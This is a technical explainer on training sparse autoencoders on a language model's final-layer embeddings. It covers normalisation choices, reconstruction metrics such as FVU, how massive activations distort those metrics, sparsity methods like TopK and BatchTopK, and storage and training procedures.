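# Sparse autoencoders on a language model's final-layer embeddings: training, next-token prediction and reconstruction cost

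## The last vector of a language model and what a sparse autoencoder does with it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers train SAEs on the vectors that a language model computes, in the hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can name. Most published SAEs use vectors from the middle of the model, but an SAE can also use the last vector, which the model turns directly into probabilities for the next piece of text. If researchers replace this last vector with the SAE's approximation, they can calculate exactly how the prediction changes, though there are also reasons to prefer an earlier layer.

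### One position on its way through the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The backbone is the pretrained model that supplies the vectors, and its weights stay frozen throughout.

Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the computation in a few lines. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector of $d$ numbers, and the work at a position starts from the vector of the token there, $h^0$. (In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that turns up often in work on SAEs, $d$ is 768.) The vector then passes through $L$ blocks. Block $l$ computes an attention output $a^l$, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward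 output $f^l$, which involves no other position directly. It adds both to the vector that it received:

$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + f^l$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its vectors are often called embeddings, but they avoid that word because they believe that part of the vector holds information about tokens other than the one at that position. They also note that without the terms that the blocks add to the sum, a model could only map the current token directly to scores for the next one, so at best it would approximate how often each token follows each other token.

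The final-layer embedding is the vector at one position after the last block. Two operations separate it from the prediction. The final normalisation rescales it, and then the output layer (also known as the unembedding or the language-model head) turns the result into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, $\ell$:

$$x = \gamma \odot \frac{h^L - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \ell = W_U\, x$$

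Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ entries of $h^L$, the learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same for every input, and $W_U$ is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. Many newer models don't subtract the mean, and divide by the root mean square instead of $\sigma$. "The final-layer embedding" can mean either $h^L$ or $x$, so descriptions need to specify whether the vector comes from before or after the final normalisation.

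The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities, $p_v = e^{\ell_v} / \sum_w e^{\ell_w}$. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding a constant $c$ to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because the factor $e^c$ cancels.

Next-token cross-entropy measures how good such a prediction is. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the first of the three tokens came next, the loss is $-\ln 0.665 = 0.41$. Now suppose an approximation of the vector shifts the logits to 1.5, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122, and the loss rises by about 0.2 to 0.60.

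The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two predictions and can be computed without knowing the actual next token. For the original probabilities $p$ and the altered ones $q$, it is $\sum_v p_v \ln (p_v / q_v)$, which is 0.029 in the example. It equals the change in loss averaged over all three possible next tokens, weighted by the backbone's own probabilities. This average is much smaller than 0.2 because the altered prediction would have had a lower loss than the original, 1.10 against 1.41, if the second token had come next. The KL divergence is never negative, even though the loss can fall by chance at a single position.

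### Encoder, sparse code, dictionary, reconstruction

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, state the basic idea as an approximation. In the notation used above for the normalised final vector (the same formula works for $h^L$ or for a vector from any other layer), it reads

$$x \;\approx\; \hat{x} = b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i$$

The encoder computes the numbers $c_i$ from $x$ with one matrix multiplication, followed by a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. Each $c_i$ is called a latent, and together they form the sparse code. Every latent has a fixed direction $d_i$, a vector with as many entries as $x$, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active (nonzero) latent by its direction and adds the results to a constant vector $b$, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Several training methods adjust the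 encoder and decoder together so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while few latents are active.

There is no particular reason for any one of the vector's $d$ coordinates to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues observe that, setting normalisation aside, the model behaves the same if the whole residual stream is rotated and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match. We therefore have to look for meaningful directions other than the coordinate axes.

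There may also be more features than coordinates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent several artificial features in fewer dimensions and then recover them. In one case, with five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were active most of the time gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, the network stored more of them along overlapping directions. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but the interference is low if few features are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is unclear how far results from such small networks carry over to real ones.

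A dictionary of only $d$ directions could not list all the features in superposition, so the SAE gets many more than $d$. There is further reason to expect more features than dimensions in the last vector, because the output layer of GPT-2 small computes scores for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary from just 768 numbers. This does not prove that the backbone stores its features in superposition there, but 768 directions are probably too few to describe what the vector holds.

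With more directions than dimensions, however, many different codes produce the same vector, and only the requirement that the code be sparse makes it possible to find the right one. Even then, as Bricken and colleagues point out, solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable in general. They chose a one-pass encoder over stronger search methods partly because it can handle billions of training vectors. They also worried that a powerful enough algorithm might extract features from the vector that the language model itself cannot.

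Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the mathematics to Mallat and Zhang, who in 1993 represented signals as sparse sums over an overcomplete dictionary, and to Olshausen and Field, who in 1996 learned the dictionary from data, in their case natural images. A few groups tried the idea on language models from 2021 on, but it caught on in 2023 with two papers. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues worked on the 512 feed-forward neurons of a model with a single block, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. These neurons sit inside the block, so the vector they form is not a final-layer embedding.

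*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024 Anthropic had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had scaled it to GPT-4. More recent papers often use the latents as a ready-made feature space for other tasks. For example, *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for latents that a fine-tuning dataset never activates and generates new training examples to activate them.

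Two numbers describe how an SAE performs on its own terms. L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per position. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the embeddings around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

with both sums over all positions in a test set. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that returned the mean vector every time would score 1. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio under the name of normalised mean squared error.

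Low L0 and low FVU are desirable but not enough. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store every possible vector as its own direction and reconstruct perfectly with one active latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. Good reconstruction also becomes trivial as L0 approaches $d$. FVU weights errors in all directions equally, whether or not the output layer is sensitive to them. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models the rows of $W_U$ mostly lie in a relatively small share of the available dimensions, so the output layer is more sensitive to some directions than others.

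### For and against the last layer

What sets the last vector apart is how little comes after it. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error of an SAE trained after the final normalisation. Since the output layer is a single matrix, the backbone's logits split exactly into

$$\ell = W_U b + \sum_i c_i\, W_U d_i + W_U e$$

Each active latent contributes a fixed list of scores, $W_U d_i$, scaled by how active it is, and the last term is the part of the logits that the SAE loses. In the three-token example, the embedding is (2, 1) and the rows of the output layer are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which gives the logits 2, 1 and 0. If the reconstruction is (1.5, 1), the error is (0.5, 0). Multiplying this error by $W_U$ gives the lost part of the logits, which is 0.5 for the first token and 0 for the others. The increase in loss can then be computed by applying a softmax to the logits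 with and without this part.

If the SAE works on $h^L$ instead, before the final normalisation, an error also changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the contributions are no longer exactly additive. The effect on the prediction can still be written as one short formula.

No such formula is available in practice at a middle layer. The altered vector goes through every remaining nonlinear block, and attention can carry the change to later positions. Measuring the approximation's effect therefore requires running the rest of the backbone. No attention remains after the last block, so a change at one position can affect only the prediction at that position.

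Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the residual-stream vector at the first position of a text is more than ten times as long as the vectors at other positions, except in the earliest layers and the last. They hypothesize that the extra length helps attention at later positions, and that the backbone may subtract it at the end, when no attention layers remain to use it.

*SAEdit* (2025) notes that SAEs are typically trained on intermediate layers, but it trains one on the final output of T5, a text encoder, because the image generator receives exactly those vectors. The same reasoning applies to a language model when we want to study its predictions, because the output layer receives the final-layer embedding.

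Gao and colleagues instead wanted a layer near the end of the network that would hold many features "without being specialized for next-token predictions". They chose a point five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and layer 8 of the 12 in GPT-2 small. By the last block, the backbone may have dropped, or at least shrunk, information about the text that doesn't bear on the very next token. That loss matters to someone who wants to catalogue what the model represents, but hardly to someone who wants to explain or reproduce the next-token distribution, because they need the specialised vector.

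Their other two observations are harder to dismiss. They dropped the last layer of GPT-2 small because early SAE trials there gave results they call qualitatively worse than at layer 8. They don't say how the results were worse, and the trials covered only one small model. They also compared layers directly by inserting reconstructions into the residual stream and measuring the damage to predictions. After the eleventh block, and especially after the twelfth and last (before the final normalisation), the normalised error could be lower than at earlier layers while the predictions suffered more. This problem concerns next-token prediction itself, so it remains even when the SAE is used for a different purpose. A good FVU at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions.

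The latents also seem to become less interpretable with depth. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe a latent from passages on which it was active, then use the description to predict where else it would be active. They scored the latent by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In early layers, SAE latents scored much higher than directions found by simpler methods, but in the final layer of the residual stream they scored only slightly higher.

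Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well late in the network, but they also note that the test may be flawed. Late features are often easiest to explain by the tokens they make more likely, and the model that wrote the descriptions was given only the input text. I see no way to separate the two explanations from this experiment alone, but the scoring problem is easy to fix at the last layer, where $W_U d_i$ directly shows which tokens a feature makes more likely.

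### Three ways to predict from an SAE

Once an SAE exists for the final-layer embeddings, there are three ways to get a next-token prediction out of it.

- The frozen output layer on the reconstruction. One puts $\hat{x}$ where $x$ was and lets the backbone finish as usual. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the name "proxy predictor" for a model that runs in this way on a reconstruction, at whichever layer the SAE sits.
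- A refitted classifier on the reconstruction. One discards $W_U$ and trains a new next-token classifier that takes $\hat{x}$ as its input, so that it can adapt to the errors that the SAE typically makes.
- A refitted classifier on the latents. One trains the new classifier on the sparse code $c$ and skips the decoder. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) does something similar with probes, which are small classifiers for a given property of the text. On data unlike the training data, its probes on SAE latents still fell well short of probes on the raw activations. Those probes did not predict next tokens, so the result is only a warning for this case.

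The two refitted options are closely related if the classifier is linear. *Follow the Features* (2026) notes that the reconstruction is an affine function of the latents, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Any linear classifier on $\hat{x}$ is therefore also a linear classifier on $c$. The reverse does not hold, because a classifier on $c$ can give each latent a list of token scores that no matrix acting on the $d$ numbers of $\hat{x}$ could produce.

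## Choosing and preparing the embeddings

In work on SAEs, "the last layer" of a backbone can mean the vector that enters the last block ($h^{L-1}$), the vector that leaves it ($h^L$), or the output of the final normalisation ($x$). For next-token prediction, $x$ is usually the best choice because the output layer acts directly on it, and the normalisation has already removed information in $h^L$ that can't affect the prediction.

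### Before or after the final normalisation

GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm, while Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\; h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Multiplying $h$ by any positive number scales $h - \mu$, $\sigma$ and $\lVert h \rVert$ by the same factor, which cancels in the normalization. The length of $h^L$ therefore has no effect on the logits, except through the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. LayerNorm also removes any number added equally to all $d$ entries.

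An SAE trained on $h^L$ still has to reproduce its length, because the squared error counts it. For example, suppose the model uses RMSNorm with every entry of $\gamma$ equal to 1, and $h = (3, 4)$. The reconstructions (2.7, 3.6) and (3.4, 3.7) both have a squared error of 0.25. The first is a shorter copy of $h$, so it normalises to the same vector as $h$, (0.85, 1.13), and the prediction doesn't change. The second normalises to (0.96, 1.04), which changes the logits. The loss is the same for both, so training uses part of the SAE's capacity to reduce errors in length that don't affect the prediction.

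After the normalisation, the autoencoder has almost no variation in length to learn. Ignoring $\gamma$ and $\beta$, both formulas give every vector a length of exactly $\sqrt{d}$, which is 27.7 in GPT-2 small. Errors in length still matter, and the squared error rightly counts them, because a reconstruction that is 10% too short makes every logit 10% smaller, which flattens the probabilities.

The main reason to choose $h^L$ anyway is to compare it with other layers, since it belongs to the same running sum as the vectors before it. The case for $h^{L-1}$ is weaker because a whole block, including attention, still separates it from the output layer, and it can differ greatly from $h^L$. Many models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few positions. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through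 seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early attention or feed-forward steps add the large values to the residual stream, where they stay until a few late steps add roughly opposite values. In six of the seven models, at least one of these cancelling steps is inside the last block. In Llama 3 8B, the only one is the last feed-forward step, so the massive activations are present in $h^{L-1}$ and gone from $h^L$.

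Published "last-layer" SAEs are not all trained on vectors from the same point in the model. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) took the vectors for their last-layer experiment before the final normalisation, whereas *SAEdit* used the final output of its text encoder.

Labels can also be misread. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, numbers blocks from 0 and uses `resid_pre` for the vector that enters a block and `resid_post` for the vector that leaves it. An SAE labelled "layer 11, `resid_pre`" for GPT-2 small therefore uses the vector after eleven of the twelve blocks. With `resid_post` it would use $h^L$, still before the final normalisation. If the label is unclear, one can multiply the vector by $W_U$ and compare the result with the backbone's logits. The vector is $x$ if they match directly, and $h^L$ if they match only when the final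 normalisation is applied first.

### Shifting and scaling

Most pipelines shift or rescale the vectors before training and undo the change afterwards.

Subtracting the mean vector $\bar{x}$ doesn't change the FVU of a given reconstruction, because FVU already measures variance around the mean. But it means the SAE doesn't have to learn the mean. The mean contributes the same scores, $W_U \bar{x}$, at every position, so using active latents to represent it would be wasteful.

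Dividing all vectors by one constant $s$ divides every squared error by $s^2$, but doesn't change FVU or the weight of each position relative to the others. The constant matters mainly when the training method adds a penalty on the size of the latents. That penalty shrinks by a factor of $s$ rather than $s^2$, which changes the balance between accuracy and sparsity. A penalty coefficient that works well at one layer can be far too weak at another where the vectors are longer, unless both sets are first scaled to the same average length. TopK training avoids this problem because it fixes the number of active latents directly, although the scale can still affect which learning rate works.

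Dividing each vector by its own length makes the same percentage error count equally in the SAE's training, whether the vector was long or short. Suppose two vectors have lengths of 10 and 100, and the SAE's reconstruction of each is off by 10% of its length. The squared errors are 1 and 100, so the longer vector counts a hundred times as much in training. With unit-length vectors, both squared errors are 0.01.

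One normally has to save each vector's length in order to restore it. This is unnecessary for vectors taken just before the final normalisation, which removes the length anyway. But if one subtracts the mean before scaling to unit length, the original vector is $h = \bar{h} + r u$, where $\bar{h}$ is the mean, $u$ is the unit-length vector that the SAE sees and $r$ is the saved length. The direction of $h$ then depends on $r$, so discarding $r$ would change the prediction.

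Delisle and Tan compared several of these options, but only at middle layers. Their unit-length version subtracted the mean, saved $r$ and used it to rescale the reconstruction. In GPT-2, the FVU was 0.0044 with this version and 0.0043 without it, and the cross-entropy using the reconstruction was slightly worse (4.129 against 4.114). In Pythia-1.4B, the cross-entropy was slightly better (3.193 against 3.196). I would not expect unit length to help much after the final normalisation either, because the vectors there already have nearly equal lengths.

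### When one direction dominates the variance

Massive activations can make FVU look far better than it should. The tool for seeing this is the first principal component, which is the direction along which the vectors vary most. Let $w_1$ be the share of the total variance that lies along it. FVU then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\, \mathrm{FVU}_{1} + (1 - w_1)\, \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

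Here $\mathrm{FVU}_1$ is the fraction of variance left unexplained along the dominant direction, and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is the same fraction for all the other directions combined. If the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost exactly, the first term is close to zero and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the reported FVU. With $w_1 = 0.99$, a reported FVU of 0.003 would then mean that the SAE misses 30% of the remaining variance.

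Delisle and Tan tested this on nine models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They collected 5 million vectors from the output of a middle block of each model as it processed Wikipedia text. On these vectors they trained TopK SAEs with $4d$ latents, of which at most 64 could be active at once, usually with several random seeds. On held-out text, the approximation above was accurate to within 0.2%. The table gives five of their results, with blocks numbered from 0.

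| Backbone | Block used | Blocks in total | Variance along the dominant direction | Total FVU | FVU of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14 | 28 | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 12 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 32 | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 | 24 | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 42 | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The Qwen SAE's total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is close to zero, over a hundred times lower than the Gemma SAE's. However, it misses a third of the variance outside a single direction, a larger share than the Gemma SAE misses.

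The dominant direction also uses up latents. At positions with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents had directions at least partly aligned with it. One latent could represent this direction, but the TopK objective does not favour that solution. If $v$ is the dominant direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, two latents with directions $\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u$ and $\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$ can also produce $v$ exactly, because their $u$ parts cancel. This works for any $u$ and any angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, so SAEs trained with different random seeds end up with different sets of latents.

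These arbitrary latents can then seem like the most important ones in the dictionary, because removing one breaks the cancellation and badly damages the prediction. In the five most affected backbones, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no close match in an SAE trained with another seed. Among 50 latents chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would have lacked a match.

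As a remedy, Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training and adding its exact contribution back to the reconstruction. In the affected backbones, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The rest of the vector was also reconstructed more accurately, by 34% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they measured. Part of the gain comes from the one extra number the remedy needs per position, but most of it remained when they removed one latent to compensate.

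The results above are for middle layers. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on the output of the last block in one backbone, Pythia-1.4B, and did not find the problem there. The dominant direction held only 11% of the variance before the final normalisation, 96% of the top 50 latents already had a match, and removing the direction brought no improvement. This fits the finding that late steps cancel the massive activations, and Gao and colleagues' observation that the first-position vector in GPT-2 small is no longer unusually long at the last layer.

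In Pythia-160M, a smaller backbone, the dominant direction held 45% of the variance in the vectors that enter the last block, 64% in the vectors that leave it and only 6% after the final normalisation. If an SAE reproduced the dominant direction almost exactly, as at the middle layers, its FVU would understate the error in the rest by a factor of about 2.8 on $h^L$ and 1.06 on $x$. Two Pythia models can't establish a general rule, but computing $w_1$ takes little compute, and anyone who trains on $h^L$ should check it and report $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ if $w_1$ is large.

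Reconstruction at the last layer can hurt next-token prediction even without a dominant direction. In the same Pythia-1.4B experiment, the cross-entropy with the reconstruction in place was 3.23 at block 12 and 3.67 at block 23, the last block. Removing the dominant direction at block 23 lowered the cross-entropy by less than 0.002, so massive activations can't explain why the last layer did so much worse than block 12 in this model.

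### Leaving out the outliers

A simpler remedy is to drop the positions where massive activations occur. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first position of each text cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, and the drop was similar in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% because massive activations also occur at later positions. When Delisle and Tan turned off the special token that Llama's tokenizer puts at the start of every text, the share was still 91% after they dropped the first position.

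Filtering by length removes outliers at any position, but an SAE trained on the filtered vectors does badly on the excluded ones. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on GPT-2's middle-layer vectors, excluding any more than ten times the median length. It was marginally better than the standard SAE on ordinary positions, but when they used it at every position, the cross-entropy was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. It is therefore safer to keep the backbone's original vector at the filtered positions. This has little downside at the last layer, where skipping a position affects only that position's prediction.

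Such choices also make published FVU figures hard to compare. The OpenAI SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 first rescale each vector to unit length. Delisle and Tan measured one of these SAEs on both the original and the rescaled vectors. The FVU of the remaining positions was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original vectors, but 1.03 times on the rescaled ones. To interpret an FVU, we need to know which vectors it was measured on and which positions were left out.

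### Text, held-out documents and storage

The SAE can only learn directions that its training text uses, so the text should resemble what the SAE will later process. *SAEdit* edits images, mostly of people, and trained its SAE on 2 million general image captions and 10 million captions about people, about 800 million tokens in total. An SAE for next-token prediction on general text needs a broader mixture, and one for a coding assistant needs a lot of code. The training set should also leave out padding, the meaningless tokens that fill up short texts in a batch.

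The training and test texts should also be as long as the texts in the intended use, because length affects the FVU. Delisle and Tan evaluated a released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a middle layer, on pieces of different lengths. Its total FVU was 0.024 with 128 tokens per piece, 0.063 with 512 and 0.119 with 2,049. The total rose because longer pieces contain fewer first positions per token, and so less of the variance that is easy to explain. Outside the dominant direction, the FVU fell from 0.194 to 0.178, so the SAE had not got worse.

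Neighbouring vectors from the same document tend to resemble each other, so a training batch from a single document would push the SAE towards that document's topic. Pipelines therefore usually collect vectors from many documents in a large buffer, draw batches from it at random and refill it as it empties. The test set should likewise consist of whole held-out documents, because vectors held out at random positions would closely resemble the training vectors around them. The mean, any scaling constant and the dominant direction should be computed from the training documents alone. Next-token prediction also requires pairing each vector with the token that followed it and dropping the last position of each text, which has no next token.

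Storage is often the tightest constraint. Gemma-2-2B has vectors of 2,304 numbers, and at 2 bytes per number, 100 million of them take up

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}304 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 460.8 \text{ billion bytes},$$

or about 461 GB. A billion vectors would need 4.6 TB. The tokens themselves are tiny by comparison: at 4 bytes each, 100 million of them fit in 0.4 GB. Many pipelines therefore store only the text, run the backbone during training and discard each vector after use. The price is that every new training run has to pay for the backbone's computation again, unless one trains several SAEs at once on the same stream of vectors.

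Storing the vectors makes more sense for a small dataset that will be reused. Delisle and Tan's 5 million vectors take up about 23 GB for Gemma-2-2B, and their 20,000 training steps of 4,096 vectors each used every vector about 16 times on average. At the last layer, one can also use the stored $x$, the next token and a copy of $W_U$ to compute the loss for both the original and the reconstruction without running the backbone again. The logits don't need to be stored, and they would take up far more space than the vectors because each vector has one logit for every token in the vocabulary.

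## Training the autoencoder

Training needs nothing from the backbone except the embeddings. It adjusts the SAE's two weight matrices and two bias vectors to bring the reconstructions as close to the embeddings as the sparsity limit allows. Most of the evidence on how to train SAEs well comes from middle layers, so the published settings are only starting points for the final layer.

### The equations and the training step

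The encoder computes one number for each of the $m$ latents, its pre-activation, and a function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then builds the reconstruction:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad c = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, c + b$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, with $d$ entries, $z$ holds the $m$ pre-activations, and $c$ holds the $m$ latents. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, written $w_i$, determines how strongly latent $i$ responds to $x$, and the matching entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ raises or lowers that response by a fixed amount. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$. The encoder subtracts the constant vector $b$, and the decoder adds it back. For GPT-2 small and 16,384 latents, the two matrices together hold about 25 million numbers.

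Gao and colleagues start with random directions of length 1 and set each encoder row parallel to its direction. They set $b$ to the geometric median of a sample of vectors, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. Training then repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of embeddings at random from the buffer. Batches of 2,048 or 4,096 are common. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 so that many processors could share the work, and found that batch size hardly affected the final error once the other settings suited it.
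2. Encode the batch, which gives $m$ pre-activations per position.
3. Sparsify, by setting all but a few of them to zero.
4. Decode what remains into reconstructions.
5. Compute the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, average it over the batch and add any sparsity penalty. (Some methods use the change in the backbone's predictions here instead.)
6. Compute the gradient of this loss and let an optimiser, usually Adam, adjust the weights and biases.
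7. Rescale every direction $d_i$ to length 1.

If the loss penalises large latents, the last step, rescaling the directions, stops training from lowering the penalty without making the code sparser. Without this step, training could halve every latent and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty but leave the reconstructions unchanged. Multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its direction also prevents this and makes the rescaling unnecessary. Methods without a penalty don't need either fix, but Gao and colleagues found that rescaling still lowered the error slightly.

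### One forward pass

The table shows how an SAE with two-dimensional inputs, four latents and no biases processes the input (1.5, 2.2) with two different encoders. The first encoder is tied, meaning that it is the transpose of the decoder, so each pre-activation is the dot product of the input with that latent's decoder direction. The second encoder's rows differ from the decoder directions.

| Latent | Direction | Pre-activation, tied encoder | Different encoder row | Pre-activation, different encoder |
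|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.5 | (1, −0.75) | −0.15 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2.2 | (−1.33, 1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.66 | (1.67, 0) | 2.5 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −1.5 | (−1, 0) | −1.5 |

If the SAE keeps only the largest latent ($k = 1$), the tied encoder reconstructs the input well. Latent 3 has an activation of 2.66, so the reconstruction is 2.66 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.596, 2.128), with a squared error of 0.0144.

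With $k = 2$, the reconstruction gets worse even though it uses another latent. Latent 2 is now active at 2.2, which changes the reconstruction to (1.596, 4.328) and raises the squared error to about 4.54. Latent 3 already supplies nearly all of the second coordinate, and latent 2 supplies it again. The tied encoder measures each direction separately, so it counts the overlap between them twice.

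The same two directions can reproduce the input exactly, with latent 3 at 2.5 and latent 2 at 0.2. The different encoder computes these values. Its row for latent 2 has a negative first entry, which subtracts the part of the second coordinate that latent 3 supplies. Its row for latent 1 is at right angles to direction 3, so the part of the input along direction 3 does not activate latent 1.

However, this encoder does worse than the tied encoder on some inputs. For (2, 0) with $k = 2$, its error is 11.1, compared with 1.44 for the tied encoder. No single matrix can undo the overlaps for every combination of active latents, so training has to find the encoder with the lowest average error on real embeddings. Most SAEs therefore learn the encoder separately and use the decoder's transpose only as a starting point. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tested full tying at layer 8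 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Tying left fewer latents unused but made the reconstructions worse.

### Four ways to make the code sparse

Published SAEs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and in the penalty that goes with it.

| Method | Value of latent $c_i$ | Penalty added to the squared error | What sets L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | $z_i$ if positive, otherwise 0 | $\lambda \sum_i c_i$ | $\lambda$, by trial and error |
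| TopK | $z_i$ if among the $k$ largest at its position, otherwise 0 | none | $k$, exactly |
| BatchTopK | $z_i$ if among the $Bk$ largest in a batch of $B$ positions, otherwise 0 | none | $k$, on average |
| JumpReLU | $z_i$ if above a learned threshold $\theta_i$, otherwise 0 | $\lambda \times$ number of active latents | $\lambda$, by trial and error |

**ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the method Bricken and colleagues used in 2023. The aim is to limit the number of active latents, but that number gives no gradient because it doesn't change when a latent changes slightly. The L1 penalty instead uses the sum of the latents, which does give a gradient and is zero only when every latent is zero.

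However, the sum also penalizes the size of each active latent. Suppose only latent 3 from the example is active. The squared error is smallest when the latent's value is 2.66, but the squared error plus the penalty is smallest at $2.66 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ that is 2.46, and the squared error rises from 0.0144 to 0.0544 without making the code any sparser. This effect is called shrinkage. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured it in a one-block model and in Pythia-2.8B, and found that it got worse as $\lambda$ increased. In their design, one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another estimates their values, and the penalty applies only to the first part.

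Gao and colleagues kept a trained dictionary and its choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the latent values that gave the lowest error. For ReLU SAEs, these values were larger on average than the original ones, as expected from shrinkage. Using them improved both reconstruction and next-token loss, but closed only part of the gap with TopK SAEs.

Shrinkage should do more harm on $x$, where it usually flattens the probabilities, than on $h^L$, where the final normalisation cancels part of it.

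**TopK** has no penalty and therefore no shrinkage. It also fixes L0 in advance, which makes SAEs easy to compare. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at the same L0, and the difference grew with the width of the dictionary. However, TopK gives every position the same number of latents regardless of how much information its vector holds, which Gao and colleagues call probably suboptimal.

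**BatchTopK** fixes the total number of active latents across the batch, so the number can vary between positions. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that some positions used a single latent and others more than 80. The positions with very few were mainly the special token at the start of a text, whose vector carries little information. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes TopK as in effect applying a separate penalty for each active latent at each position, and BatchTopK as applying the same penalty across the whole batch. With BatchTopK, a latent stays active wherever it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh that shared penalty.

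At layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and damaged predictions less. It also did better than JumpReLU on both measures in GPT-2 small. In Gemma, BatchTopK always had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it damaged predictions less only at $k = 16$, not at $k = 32$ or $k = 64$.

BatchTopK needs a change before it is used for prediction, because whether a latent stays active during training depends on the other positions in the batch. If those include later positions from the same text, the code could carry a little information about the tokens the backbone is supposed to predict. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training. They average the smallest active latent value from each of many batches and set every latent below that average to zero. As *Understanding AI from the Inside*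 (2026) notes, the code for one input then no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

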